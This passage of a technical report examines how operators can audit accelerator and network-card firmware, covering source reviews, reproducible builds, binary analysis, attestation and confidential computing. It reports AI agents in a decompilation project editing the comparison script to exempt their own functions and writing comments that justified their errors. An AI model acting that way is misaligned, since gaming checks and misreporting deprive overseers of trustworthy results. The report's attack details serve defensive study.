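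All three teams relied heavily on reading code and design documents. Microsoft's emulator, Cornelius, ran the TDX firmware on an ordinary Windows computer, which let the team test suspected flaws without special hardware. The second Google team wrote a toolkit for experiments on a real machine and used Google's Gemini models to help analyse the code. The team also ran two established code-analysis tools, CodeQL and Frama-C, which produced few findings.

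Much of the trouble came from live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. Hania and colleagues found that a malicious host could use a migration to alter the data that a virtual machine's attestation relies on. The host could then pass off its own virtual machine as a customer's and receive the customer's secrets. The sending code checked whether a virtual machine was allowed to migrate, but the receiving code did not. Each could look reasonable alone, so a reviewer had to compare them.

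Google then found another vulnerability in version 1.5 that let the host fully compromise a protected virtual machine, and four that leaked the TDX module's confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after Microsoft's review. Even so, it would be unwise to assume a product is secure after one good audit, and hiring a second team to review the most sensitive parts with different tools seems well worth the cost.

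Neither review of version 1.5 covered MCHECK, the Intel firmware that verifies a server's security configuration. Google did not have its source code. Hania and colleagues note that the security of everything they reviewed depends on MCHECK.

### How Rust and SPARK reduce the reading

In NCC Group's experience, most vulnerabilities in embedded systems come from code that reads or writes the wrong part of memory, as the first fragment can because it doesn't check the length. C leaves programmers to prevent this themselves. Rust, which Caliptra's firmware is written in, rejects many such mistakes when the code is compiled and checks for others while it runs. In ordinary Rust, an overlong name would stop the program instead of overwriting memory. An attacker could still use the flaw to crash the card, which matters if the operator fears sabotage, but not to take it over.

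Firmware must sometimes access hardware in ways that Rust cannot check, and programmers must mark those places as `unsafe`. Reviewers can therefore concentrate their search for memory errors there. Caliptra had hundreds of unsafe blocks, too many for Kisliakov and colleagues to read in the time available, so they gave priority to those that outside input could reach. Most of the blocks they saw used fixed addresses and posed no risk. The audit found only one memory-corruption problem, of low severity. Rust did not prevent either of the high-severity flaws, because one involved shared hardware and the other was a logic error.

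Formal proof can remove more of this work. SPARK is a restricted form of the Ada programming language, with tools that prove mathematically that a program has certain properties. NVIDIA has adopted it for some of its security-critical firmware. The programmer writes conditions alongside the code, as in this invented example:

```ada
procedure Set_Name (Data : Bytes; Length : Natural)
  with Pre => Length <= 32 and Length <= Data'Length;
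```

The second line requires every caller to supply a length that is at most 32 and does not exceed the data available. The tool reports any call that might break this rule. It also checks that the procedure, when given a valid length, never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. If every proof succeeds, reviewers no longer need to search that code for overruns by hand.

Reviewers still have to read the conditions being proved, any code left out of the proof and the assumptions about hardware. A proof tool would catch the recovery-flag flaw only if one condition was that no image may start without a valid signature. If that condition exempted recovery images, the proof would succeed and the flaw would remain. RAND's SL5 calls for formal verification of key components. This looks realistic for a small root of trust but much harder for all the firmware on a network card.

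### Estimating the cost of a network-card review

Suppose an operator wants a full review of a new network card whose vendor has written the root of trust in Rust and the rest of the firmware in C. Caliptra's 30 person-days are a starting point for estimating the time needed to review the root of trust. This estimate allows 60 person-days, twice as long, for each of two larger parts: the code that handles commands and updates, and the code that handles network traffic.

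| Work | Person-days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and documents | 10 | Assumption |
| Root-of-trust firmware | 30 | Caliptra audit |
| Host commands, management and updates | 60 | Twice Caliptra |
| Network-traffic code | 60 | Twice Caliptra |
| Internal boundaries (Scope 2) | 20 | Assumption |
| Physical tests of the root of trust (Scope 3) | 30 | Assumption |
| Retest and reports | 10 | Two people for a week |
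| **Total** | **220** | |

At an assumed $2,500 per person-day, the review would cost $550,000. Two people would need about five months and four people about half that, if they could divide the work evenly.

The 150 days of code reading are the least certain part of the estimate. The 2025 TDX review offers a rough check. Its five reviewers concentrated on a version with 34,862 more lines of code than its predecessor. If each spent a quarter of the five months on it, the team used about 130 person-days, or one day for every 270 lines. At that pace, 150 days would cover about 40,000 lines. If the card had 200,000 lines, reading them all would take around 740 days and cost $1.85 million. A reviewer with only 150 days would have to read the code that outsiders can reach and sample the rest, much as NCC Group did with Caliptra's unsafe blocks.

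IOActive forecasts that each later release would need 15 to 38 days of code review. At the upper figure, reviewing four releases a year would take as long as repeating the original code review annually. A vendor that sells thousands of cards can spread this cost across them, but a single operator probably could not justify it for a small order.

AI may change these figures considerably. According to IOActive, OCP will require AI-assisted review alongside expert review from 1 January 2027. Models can read all 200,000 lines at little cost, which would give experts more time to confirm findings and examine the design. Vendors will want to know where their source code goes, so the contract should specify which model the reviewer uses and who runs it.

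### No verdict, private results and deliberate bugs

Kondziela and colleagues contrast S.A.F.E. reviews, which have no pass mark, with certifications that test a product against a fixed list of requirements. A vendor can publish a report with serious unresolved findings and still have the product endorsed. The S.O.L.I.D. requirements now set a minimum standard. When a device falls short of it, the reviewer records whether the device is still secure, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Buyers have to read the findings and set their own limit, for example by refusing firmware with an open high-severity flaw in its update process.

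The vendor also decides whether anyone outside sees the results. It can delay publication until it has fixed the flaws, which protects customers who have not yet updated. It can also keep a bad result private indefinitely, so public reports probably make the industry look better than it is. An operator can avoid this problem with a purchase contract that entitles it to the short-form report for every release, including unresolved findings, before it installs the firmware.

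Any of the three code fragments above could be an honest mistake or one of d'Antoine's "bugdoors", and the vendor would repair it the same way. But backdoors are harder to deal with, because an insider whose bug is found loses little and can try again in a later release. If several serious flaws appear in code by the same author, or a repaired flaw returns, the vendor should investigate the people and accounts involved.

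A second, independent review of the same release can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds ten flaws and another finds eight, with four on both lists. The second team therefore found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 14, so about six remain.

The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice both teams tend to find the same obvious flaws, so the true number of flaws is probably higher than the estimate. The estimate is also of very little use for judging the risk of backdoors, because a skilled insider would design one to escape both teams, perhaps by splitting it between two harmless-looking pieces of code or placing it in a part outside the agreed scope.

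## Checking the firmware that is actually shipped

A source review covers the code that the reviewers read, but the vendor may have built the shipped firmware from different code. An engineer might have released the wrong version by mistake, or an attacker might have taken over the build server. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces an identical binary, an auditor can check for this by rebuilding the firmware and comparing the result with the shipped binary. If the vendor withholds the source, the auditor has to examine the binary itself.

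### Rebuilding the firmware from source

Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, describe the method, drawing on a long effort to make the Debian version of Linux reproducible. For a network card, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The vendor provides the exact version of the source, the build instructions, and a list of every tool and library with its version number.
2. The auditor installs those tools on a clean machine. They should come from their original publishers, because a copy from the vendor's build server could contain an attacker's changes.
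3. The auditor builds the firmware twice, on different dates and in different folders. If the two results differ, the process is not yet reproducible.
4. The auditor removes the signature from the shipped file, since only the vendor can create it, and hashes the rest.
5. If that hash equals the hash of the auditor's own build, the shipped binary is what the reviewed source produces.

Even when the auditor's build matches the vendor's, both can contain the same malicious code if both were built using a compiler with a backdoor.

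*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) adds that an outsider with only the published file should be able to find out which source and tools produced it. Otherwise the buyer depends on the vendor's records, which may be missing when a five-year-old card needs checking.

The common causes of differences are well known. Lamb and Zacchiroli catalogued several of the causes listed below, and *No Snake Oil* (2026) also lists changes in tool versions.

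| Cause | What changes in the binary | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The date and time of the build | Fix the date with a setting such as `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
| Folder names | Paths to the source files | Build in the same folder, or strip the paths |
| File order | The order of the firmware's parts | Sort the files first |
| Compiler version | Instructions throughout the file | Install the exact version |
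| Random identifiers | Labels that the compiler invents | Fix the random seed |
| Signing | The signature block | Remove it before comparing |
| Embedded secrets | Keys that the vendor cannot share | Keep them out of the image |

Most of these have simple remedies, but few developers apply them. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of software that runs in TEEs. Only 27 came with both source code and a reference build. The team compiled 25 of those and reproduced ten, three of them with unpublished information from the developers. One of 12 developers they interviewed called reproducibility a priority. These were applications, so the figures don't transfer directly to firmware. But TEE users have an unusually strong reason to want reproducible builds, because attestation gives them a hash that they cannot connect to source code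 without a matching build.

### When the hashes differ

An auditor can learn little from a mismatch alone, so the next step is to locate the differences. Tools such as diffoscope unpack both files and show where their contents differ.

Suppose the shipped image and the auditor's build differ in four ways. The first is a 512-byte signature, which the auditor verifies with the vendor's public key and sets aside. The second is the build date, which matches once the auditor rebuilds with the same date. The third is a set of small differences in 300 functions, which disappear when the auditor rebuilds with the right compiler version, supplied by the vendor. That leaves 48 extra bytes in the function that handles commands from the host, or about a dozen instructions on a typical 32-bit processor.

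Those 48 bytes also shift everything after them, so addresses change across the whole file. The auditor therefore has to match the files function by function and then read the function with the extra code. That code may be an urgent fix that the build server applied and nobody copied into the source archive, or it may be a backdoor. Either way, the source review did not cover those instructions, and the auditor should not approve the release until the vendor provides source that accounts for them.

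Auditors sometimes accept files that are not identical. *No Snake Oil* describes tools that classify two binaries as equivalent despite small differences, and one of them, daleq, records the reasoning so that a person can check it. This is a sensible fallback for old firmware, but an attacker could hide something in any kind of difference that the tools' rules ignore.

Another option is to run the build inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the source to the resulting binary. *Kettle* (2026) presents such attested builds as an alternative because many commercial builds are not reproducible, and one unreproducible component makes the whole check fail. An attested build could also suit a vendor that wants to keep its source private. But the buyer has to trust the TEE, and the reviews of Intel TDX show that TEEs often contain flaws.

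### The Huawei evaluation centre

The best-documented attempt to match a supplier's source to its products took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England. The centre opened in November 2010 under an agreement between the British government and Huawei, whose equipment was in the country's telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre and supplied it with source code and hardware. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved its programme of work.

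According to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year, despite the pandemic. All permanent staff needed the same clearance as British intelligence officers. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the board hired Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre.

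Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reported that the NCSC wanted every Huawei product in the UK to have repeatable builds. More than eight years after the centre opened, Huawei was still far from achieving this. The board wrote in its March 2019 report, in a passage d'Antoine quotes, that attempts to match source code to binaries had exposed wider flaws in Huawei's build process. Until Huawei fixed them, nobody could be confident that the centre was reading the code that ran in British networks. Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (2019) adds that Huawei's programmers used unsafe functions and suppressed warnings from security tools.

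The NCSC attributed these problems to poor engineering, which could leave openings for many kinds of attacker. The disorderly build process also made a backdoor harder to rule out, because it could easily have caused an unexplained difference between two binaries.

In 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds that the centre could link to their source code, with any differences easily explained. It promised the same for official releases of all network-operator products sold in the UK from December 2020. It also fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported that year. But the board found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security.

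After the United States tightened its sanctions in May 2020, the NCSC worried that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products and advised operators to stop buying them. In July, the government decided to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by 2027. The board therefore expected far fewer new products to reach the centre.

An AI operator would struggle to copy this arrangement, since getting that much access took a national government and a dedicated staff. Even then, the centre could find flaws but not make Huawei improve its engineering. A buyer should therefore ask for a successful rebuild of one release before ordering, while it still has some leverage.

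### Reading firmware without the source

When a vendor refuses to share source code, the auditor first has to extract the binary. The easiest way is to download the firmware from the vendor's website and unpack it. Reading the flash chip on a delivered card takes more work but can reveal tampering with that card. The two copies rarely match exactly, even if nobody has tampered with the card. D'Antoine notes that empty space may contain different filler bytes, and that old versions can remain in the chip because it spreads writes around to limit wear.

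Next, a disassembler translates the machine code into readable processor instructions, and a decompiler turns those into something like C. The compiler has already discarded most of the names. The vulnerable line from the earlier source-review example, which copies a name of any length into 32 bytes, might come back like this:

```c
FUN_00013a40(local_30, param_1 + 8, *(ushort *)(param_1 + 4));
```

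The auditor has to work out that the first function copies memory, that the last value comes from the sender, and that the destination holds only 32 bytes. Results also depend on the language the firmware was written in. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) found that the free decompilers handled C well but had trouble with Rust and failed on Go. So a vendor that switches to Rust helps its source reviewers but, for now, makes auditing harder for anyone who has only the binary.

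Auditors have less code to read if they compare a release with the previous one, because most functions stay the same. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) tested LILY, a tool that looks for backdoors in the source code of new releases. In one set of tests, versions of PHP differed by about 2.1 million lines, and LILY's reports averaged 11 lines. An auditor with only binaries would have to compare compiled functions instead. The comparison would also miss any backdoor already in the older version.

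Auditors can also search a binary for code with a known flaw. Cybernews' *Secret Broadcom chip flaw lets nearby hackers take over millions of routers* reports that researcher Quentin Kaiser, with help from AI, found a memory error from about 2010 in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software. According to Kaiser, Broadcom had known about the error since 2018 but published nothing because it no longer supported the software. Kaiser released a rule that detects the flawed code in router firmware, so owners can check without waiting for Broadcom or the router's maker.

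Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. It works well on code that handles network packets, and the auditor can do it on a real card or in an emulator of the card's circuits. It is poor at finding backdoors. If a backdoor opens only for one particular eight-byte value, trying every possibility at 1,000 a second would take about 585 million years. Some fuzzers do much better by observing how the program compares its input with stored values, but this doesn't work if the backdoor compares only a hash of the input.

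People have long applied these methods to network cards. In 2010 Guillaume Delugré reverse-engineered the firmware of Broadcom's NetXtreme cards, built tools to debug it on the card, and wrote replacement firmware to show that a compromised card could reach the host's memory through DMA. Hugo Landau later documented the firmware of a newer Broadcom chip, the BCM5719, and Evan Lojewski wrote an open replacement from that documentation. An owner can read and rebuild this replacement, but it would not run on a card that accepts only firmware signed by the maker.

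Binary analysis has found suspicious code in real products. In 2026, the security firm VulnCheck found a remote-control program, disguised as a normal Linux process, in the firmware of 20 router models from the Chinese maker ZBT. Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* describes two more such programs in an $88 router sold under another brand. According to TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors*, ZBT called the first program a maintenance feature for sample units but withdrew the affected firmware. These programs were fairly crude, and the researchers could simply unpack the files.

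### Testing AI agents on planted backdoors

Reading binaries takes scarce experts a long time, so the company Quesma tested whether AI agents could do it. Grabowski and colleagues took four open-source network programs written in C or Rust and hid simple backdoors in them that a skilled person could find fairly easily. They gave agents free analysis tools and the compiled programs, without source code or function names. In most tasks, an agent had to identify the function that contained the backdoor.

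Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the first results, from February 2026, solving 49% of the tasks. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists two better trade-offs between detection and false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with 17% false alarms, and GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest setting found 46% with none.

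False alarms matter because almost all firmware is clean. If an operator scanned 1,000 images and one had a backdoor, a tool with Gemini's scores would flag about 170 clean images and have roughly an even chance of catching the bad one. The false-alarm rate of zero is encouraging, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the true rate could be several per cent.

In one case that Opus 4.6 missed, the researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command that arrived in a certain network message. Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified that it ran commands, but classified this as a normal dnsmasq feature without checking where the commands came from.

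These scores are probably out of date, since the newest model listed is GPT-5.4 and later models are much better at related tasks. The harder problem is that the planted backdoors were simple, so a high score would not show that an agent could find one designed by an intelligence agency.

AI agents are good at finding accidental flaws when they can test whether a suspected flaw is real. The security firm Forescout built a system around Claude models and ran it on ten pieces of networking software, some available only as binaries. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports 99 confirmed vulnerabilities, 66 of them new. Using the models cost at most about $2,300. The search took 10 hours, and validation took another 80. An earlier Forescout project took about nine months of manual analysis, but the new figures exclude the time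 spent building the system.

Automated inspection of binaries cost about six times as much as inspection of source code and took twice as long. The system was best at finding memory errors and weaker at finding mistakes in logic or design. It rediscovered 33 of 82 known flaws, so a clean result would be weak evidence that a product was safe.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that asking an agent directly for vulnerabilities in real firmware mostly produced guesses that were hard to confirm. It worked better to have the agent identify the open-source projects inside the firmware, look for flaws in their public code, and then check whether the binary had the same flaws.

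### Rebuilding source code from the binary

By autumn 2026, AI agents could also write new source code that compiles to the same machine code as a finished program, and prove that it matched. Hobbyists call this matching decompilation, and for many video games it used to take years. In October 2026, the hobby's main progress tracker, decomp.dev, closed its public index and leaderboard because AI had turned progress into "a hollow numbers game", according to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*.

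Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann used up to 17 agents to rebuild the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. In the first month, the agents produced readable code with invented and missing logic, and a reviewing agent failed to prevent these errors. Heumann then obtained the original compiler and wrote a script that compared each rebuilt function with the original, byte for byte. The agents tried to edit the script to exempt their own functions, so he protected it against changes. After almost two more months, the agents had rebuilt 99% of the functions and exactly matched 83%.

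PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4* (2026) reports a faster project, in which agents produced 523,000 lines of source for a 2004 test version of *Resident Evil 4* in under a week, and all of it compiled to the original bytes. A surviving file of function names helped considerably, and the source needed 782 special markers to make the compiler produce the right output.

A byte-for-byte match can guide the agents because a script can check it thousands of times. There is no such test for finding a backdoor, which may be why agents did so much worse in Quesma's benchmark. The rebuilt source will also include any backdoor in the original, so somebody still has to read it. Its names and comments are only the agents' guesses. In Heumann's project, agents wrote comments justifying their mistakes, and these misled the reviewing agent until the team deleted all comments. An auditor would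 be wise to delete them too.

A looser standard may be enough for some purposes. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) reports that the security firm Intezer had agents rebuild a piece of malware, and that a comparison tool rated the copy 92.8% similar to the original. The copy would help an analyst understand how the malware works, but it could not show that the binary contains nothing else, because a backdoor can easily fit in the remaining 7%.

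### Buyers who are refused the source

A refusal to share source code now matters less to buyers than it did. Heumann estimated that the *Modern Warfare 2* project would have cost $200,000 to $250,000 at standard prices for model use, less than half the $550,000 estimated earlier for a full network-card review. The buyer would still have to pay people to read the result, and firmware for an unusual processor may be harder to match than a game. But a large operator, or several smaller ones sharing the cost, can now afford it.

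Buyers can also ask for things that vendors may find easier to give than source code, most usefully an unencrypted copy of each release, the file of function names, and the exact compiler version. The contract should permit reverse engineering, since many licences forbid it. Vendors have less reason to refuse these requests because attackers have the same AI models and can study any firmware they can unpack.

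Encryption still prevents most of this. An agent can't disassemble or compare firmware that it can't decrypt, and fuzzing a working card reveals little about the code behind its responses. Hackaday's *Hacking A Tenda AC1200 Wi-Fi Router With A CVE Combo* (2026) describes a researcher whose usual analysis failed because the maker had encrypted the firmware file. The researcher got the decrypted code and the keys only after breaking into the router, which output its password in plain text through a connector on the circuit board. A well-designed accelerator keeps its decryption key inside the chip, so an agent could not get the key or the decrypted code this way.

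Obfuscation, which scrambles code without encrypting it, gives less protection. In early 2026, a customer told the security firm Quarkslab that AI had made obfuscation useless. The firm tested AI agents on increasingly hardened programs and concluded in *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

Encryption adds little protection against tampering if the device already checks signatures. It mainly keeps the code secret, so a buyer can reasonably ask the vendor to ship the firmware unencrypted or to decrypt each release for an outside reviewer. A reviewer who receives a decrypted copy also needs proof that it matches the encrypted file customers install. The vendor could provide that proof by revealing the key for that release. If the device measures its firmware after decrypting it, the reviewer could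 instead compare the copy's hash with the one the device reports.

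## Making a device prove which firmware it runs

After an auditor approves a firmware release, the operator still has to check whether each delivered card runs it. Secure boot stops a device from starting firmware that lacks a valid signature. Measured boot records a hash of each piece of firmware as it loads, without blocking any of it. During attestation, the device sends those hashes to the operator in a signed report.

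### From the first instruction to a running device

When the power comes on, the device's first processor runs the boot ROM. To check the firmware's signature, the ROM needs the maker's public key, and nobody must be able to substitute another key. Makers prevent this with fuses, tiny links that the factory burns once and nobody can restore. Fuses take up space, so they usually hold only a hash of the key, and the firmware file carries the key itself. The ROM hashes the key in the file, compares the result with the hash in the fuses, and then uses the key to check the firmware's signature. If both checks succeed, the ROM starts the firmware, which checks the next piece of code.

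This process can fail because of small details. The H100, for example, loads its management firmware from ordinary host memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's security processor copies the first image and then verifies the copy. If it verified the image in host memory and copied it afterwards, a compromised host could swap the image between the two steps.

Signatures on old firmware also remain valid, so an attacker could install a genuine release with a known flaw. To prevent this, the maker gives each release a security version number, and the device stores in fuses the lowest number it will accept. If version 7 fixes a serious flaw, the device burns another fuse once version 7 runs, and then rejects versions 1 to 6. The operator can't reverse this if version 7 crashes training runs, so it makes sense to try such a release on a few machines first.

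Measured boot combines the hashes into a single record. Each time a piece of firmware loads, the device updates the record like this, where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values:

new record = H(old record ‖ H(firmware))

Code that loads later can add to the record but can't remove an entry. To hide one, it would have to find an input that produces a particular hash, which is infeasible with a good hash function. But if malicious code runs before anything has measured it, it can record the clean version's hash instead of its own. The ROM or a separate chip therefore has to make the first measurement.

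### DICE, SPDM and Caliptra

DICE, a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, specifies how a device derives keys from its firmware. Each device starts with a unique secret that only the earliest boot code can read. That code mixes the secret with the hash of the next piece of firmware, derives a new key from the result, and blocks access to the original secret before it hands over control. The next piece repeats the process.

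If one bit of the firmware changes, the device derives a different key. The earlier layer still issues a certificate for that key, but the certificate includes the hash of the changed firmware. Malicious firmware therefore can't use the clean version's key, and anyone who checks the hash in its certificate can detect the change.

SPDM, a standard from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages another machine uses to query the device. The two machines first agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms. The querying machine then fetches the device's certificates, requests signed measurements, and can set up an encrypted session. SPDM works over several kinds of connection, including PCIe, so an operator can use much the same software for GPUs, network cards and drives.

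Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, puts these ideas into practice. It has its own small processor, boot ROM, memory and cryptographic circuits. Its start-up goes as follows:

1. The ROM recovers the device's unique secret, which the fuses hold in scrambled form, and derives an identity key from it. The maker issues a certificate for that key.
2. The ROM mixes in a second secret that the owner can replace, and derives another identity from it. A company that buys used hardware can thus give it a new identity.
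3. The ROM checks the vendor's signature on Caliptra's own firmware, and the owner's signature too if the owner requires one.
4. The ROM measures that firmware, derives a key that depends on the measurement, and starts it.
5. Other controllers on the chip send Caliptra the hashes of their firmware, and Caliptra records them and signs reports about them.

Caliptra keeps its most sensitive keys in a vault that its firmware can use but not read, so a memory error in the firmware would not reveal them. Fuses can also revoke one of the vendor's signing keys without disabling the rest. The first generation recorded measurements of other firmware but relied on the rest of the chip to reject a bad image. A buyer who sees Caliptra on a data sheet should therefore ask which parts send it measurements and what happens when a measurement is wrong. The design also depends on correct code, and the 2023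 audit found a way to bypass its secure boot.

### Attesting one accelerator

In the H100 system that Gu and colleagues studied, for example, the verifier is a program inside a confidential virtual machine, which the host processor's TEE protects. The verifier checks whether the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware before sending it any weights.

The verifier sends the GPU a new random number for each report, and the GPU includes it in the report it signs. Without the number, an attacker could record a good report, install vulnerable firmware, and replay the recording. The same attack is possible if the verifier reuses numbers, chooses predictable ones, or doesn't check that the report contains the number it sent.

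The GPU's attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key derived from a fused secret and its firmware measurements, much as in DICE. Only one security processor can read the fused identity key. If ordinary firmware could use the signing key, a compromised version could sign the hashes of a clean one.

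The verifier also has to establish that the attestation key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. Five certificates connect the key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies two of them and the driver supplies the other three, including the root. A compromised driver could create a fake root and sign a whole false chain with it, so NVIDIA's verifier replaces the driver's root with its own local copy. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. Without this check, someone who had extracted the key from one GPU could keep impersonating that GPU after NVIDIA found out.

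The attestation report names the driver and firmware versions, and the verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed files of reference values for them. It checks the signatures on those files and compares their hashes with those in the report. An old release with a known flaw will still match its own reference file, so the operator should not accept every version for which NVIDIA has published values. It should keep a separate list of allowed releases, preferably ones whose hashes appear in a review report.

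A report can pass all these checks and still come from the wrong GPU. A malicious host could forward the verifier's random number to a clean GPU in another server, return that GPU's report, and send the weights to a compromised one. The verifier must therefore tie the report to the connection that will carry the data. Checking the report over one connection and sending data over another would still allow this substitution, unless the verifier confirmed that the same device was at the end of both. On the H100, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through SPDM and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.

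A remote customer communicates with the virtual machine and not directly with the GPU, so the customer also needs to know that the virtual machine uses the GPU that was attested. If the customer checked two unconnected reports, the host could pair a good virtual machine with a report from a GPU that the machine never uses. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on an Intel TDX processor and an H100, that includes the GPU's attestation token in the measurements that the processor's TEE signs, so the customer receives one statement about both.

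### What NVIDIA's confidential computing protects

NVIDIA assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system and boot firmware, intercept traffic to the GPU, install other firmware on it, or move it from one virtual machine to another. Confidential computing is meant to prevent such an attacker from reading or altering data, but not from making the GPU unavailable, since whoever controls the host can switch it off.

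The GPU's protection depends on the host processor's TEE because the confidential virtual machine runs the driver, which has the session keys and can fully configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's TEEs. Researchers have also broken such TEEs by physically tapping the server's memory, in an attack called *TEE.fail*.

Much of the GPU's own part remains undocumented. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA said that one of the GPU's security processors handles attestation and switches on confidential mode, but its patents assign both jobs to another. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the jobs from one processor to the other between GPU generations. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the difference may not matter for security, but an outsider can't establish which firmware does these jobs.

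The team worked around the secrecy by modifying NVIDIA's open driver and watching what it exchanged with a single H100. On the paths the team could inspect, the driver and GPU encrypted the data they transferred but left some of the surrounding information readable in shared memory. For example, a malicious host could follow the progress of commands to the GPU, and perhaps make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them by changing the markers that show which command comes next. The duration of larger transfers also revealed something about their size. The team reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the markers too.

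The team could not test the path that carries weights to the GPU, which matters most to a model's owner. Weights pass through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. The team saw CUDA request encryption keys, which suggests that it uses them, but rated the secrecy and integrity of this path as unknown.

### The cost on Blackwell GPUs

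Operators have often avoided confidential computing because they expected it to be slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without this protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX.

| Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
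| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference with unsuitable software, settings or workloads | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large differences in inference slowdown come mostly from how often the host sends the GPU a command. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer under confidential computing because it goes through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential computing made each step take 2.4 times as long. Recording the whole step in advance and submitting it as one unit reduced the slowdown to 4%. A company that tried confidential computing with standard settings and gave up may have seen a slowdown caused more by its software than by its hardware.

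Training is harder to improve because GPUs constantly exchange results and must encrypt all of that traffic. On a training run that costs $100 million, a 10–13% loss adds more than $10 million. Copying data from the host is also slow, at roughly 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Filling a B200's 183 GB of memory would take about 18 seconds, though this hardly matters for a model that then stays loaded for days.

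Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in low figures, but they published the bad results along with the good ones and explained the causes. They measured only speed within one server, and did not test whether the protection holds or how long attestation takes.

### Ascend-CC and an untrusted host

Designers can avoid this dependence on the host processor. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) modifies the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that the customer has to trust only the accelerator. The accelerator receives the model and data encrypted, blocks host access while it holds them unencrypted, and runs only the operations that the model's owner approved.

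The protection slowed inference by 0.91% for a very small model and by 0.028% for one with 8 billion parameters, and it needed no new circuits. This makes the SL5 draft's requirement for accelerator-controlled memory look more achievable, at least for accelerators whose existing hardware can block the host. But the card had only 32 GB of memory, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about models spread across hundreds of accelerators. The design also doesn't address side channels. Only someone who can change the accelerator's firmware can build it. Several members of the team worked at Huawei, but a buyer of NVIDIA GPUs would have to persuade NVIDIA to change the firmware.

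Even if customers don't have to trust the host, they still have to trust the accelerator's maker. A customer who distrusts Huawei gains little from a design that relies on Huawei's chip and firmware for all its protection.

### Mali GPUs without a signature check

A device with secure boot can still run altered firmware if secure boot doesn't cover all of its processors. Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small boards, contain a microcontroller that schedules work. The host's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware at start-up, and Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *MOLE* that nothing verified it. An attacker who controlled the operating system could therefore install altered firmware.

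Researchers had designed several TEEs for these GPUs that hid data from the operating system but treated the microcontroller as a harmless part of the GPU. The altered firmware waited until the TEE had decrypted the data for processing, then read it directly. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports a theft rate of over 40 megabytes per second, fast enough to copy a 16 GB model in less than seven minutes. The firmware could also change an AI model's answers without any visible sign.

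These TEEs were vulnerable partly because their designers had kept them small to leave fewer places for bugs. Lu and colleagues put this kind of TEE at about 5,000 lines of code. The firmware-handling code has about 60,000, so moving it inside the TEE would make the trusted part many times larger.

Hasan's proposed defence, FAARM, adds only a check of the finished firmware. The processor's most privileged software verifies the maker's signature, compares the version number with the last one it accepted, and locks the firmware's memory against later changes. This took 1.34 milliseconds on average in a software simulation, not on a Mali GPU. The version rule needs work because it accepts only a number higher than the last one. Taken literally, this would stop a phone from restarting with the firmware it already had.

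Mali GPUs aren't used to train large models, and Lu and colleagues note that NVIDIA has a processor for verifying firmware and that AMD does not allow modified firmware on its equivalent scheduler. Data-centre operators can still usefully ask whether the firmware is verified on every controller in an accelerator or network card, including those the vendor describes as unrelated to security.

### Supermicro's three rounds of repairs

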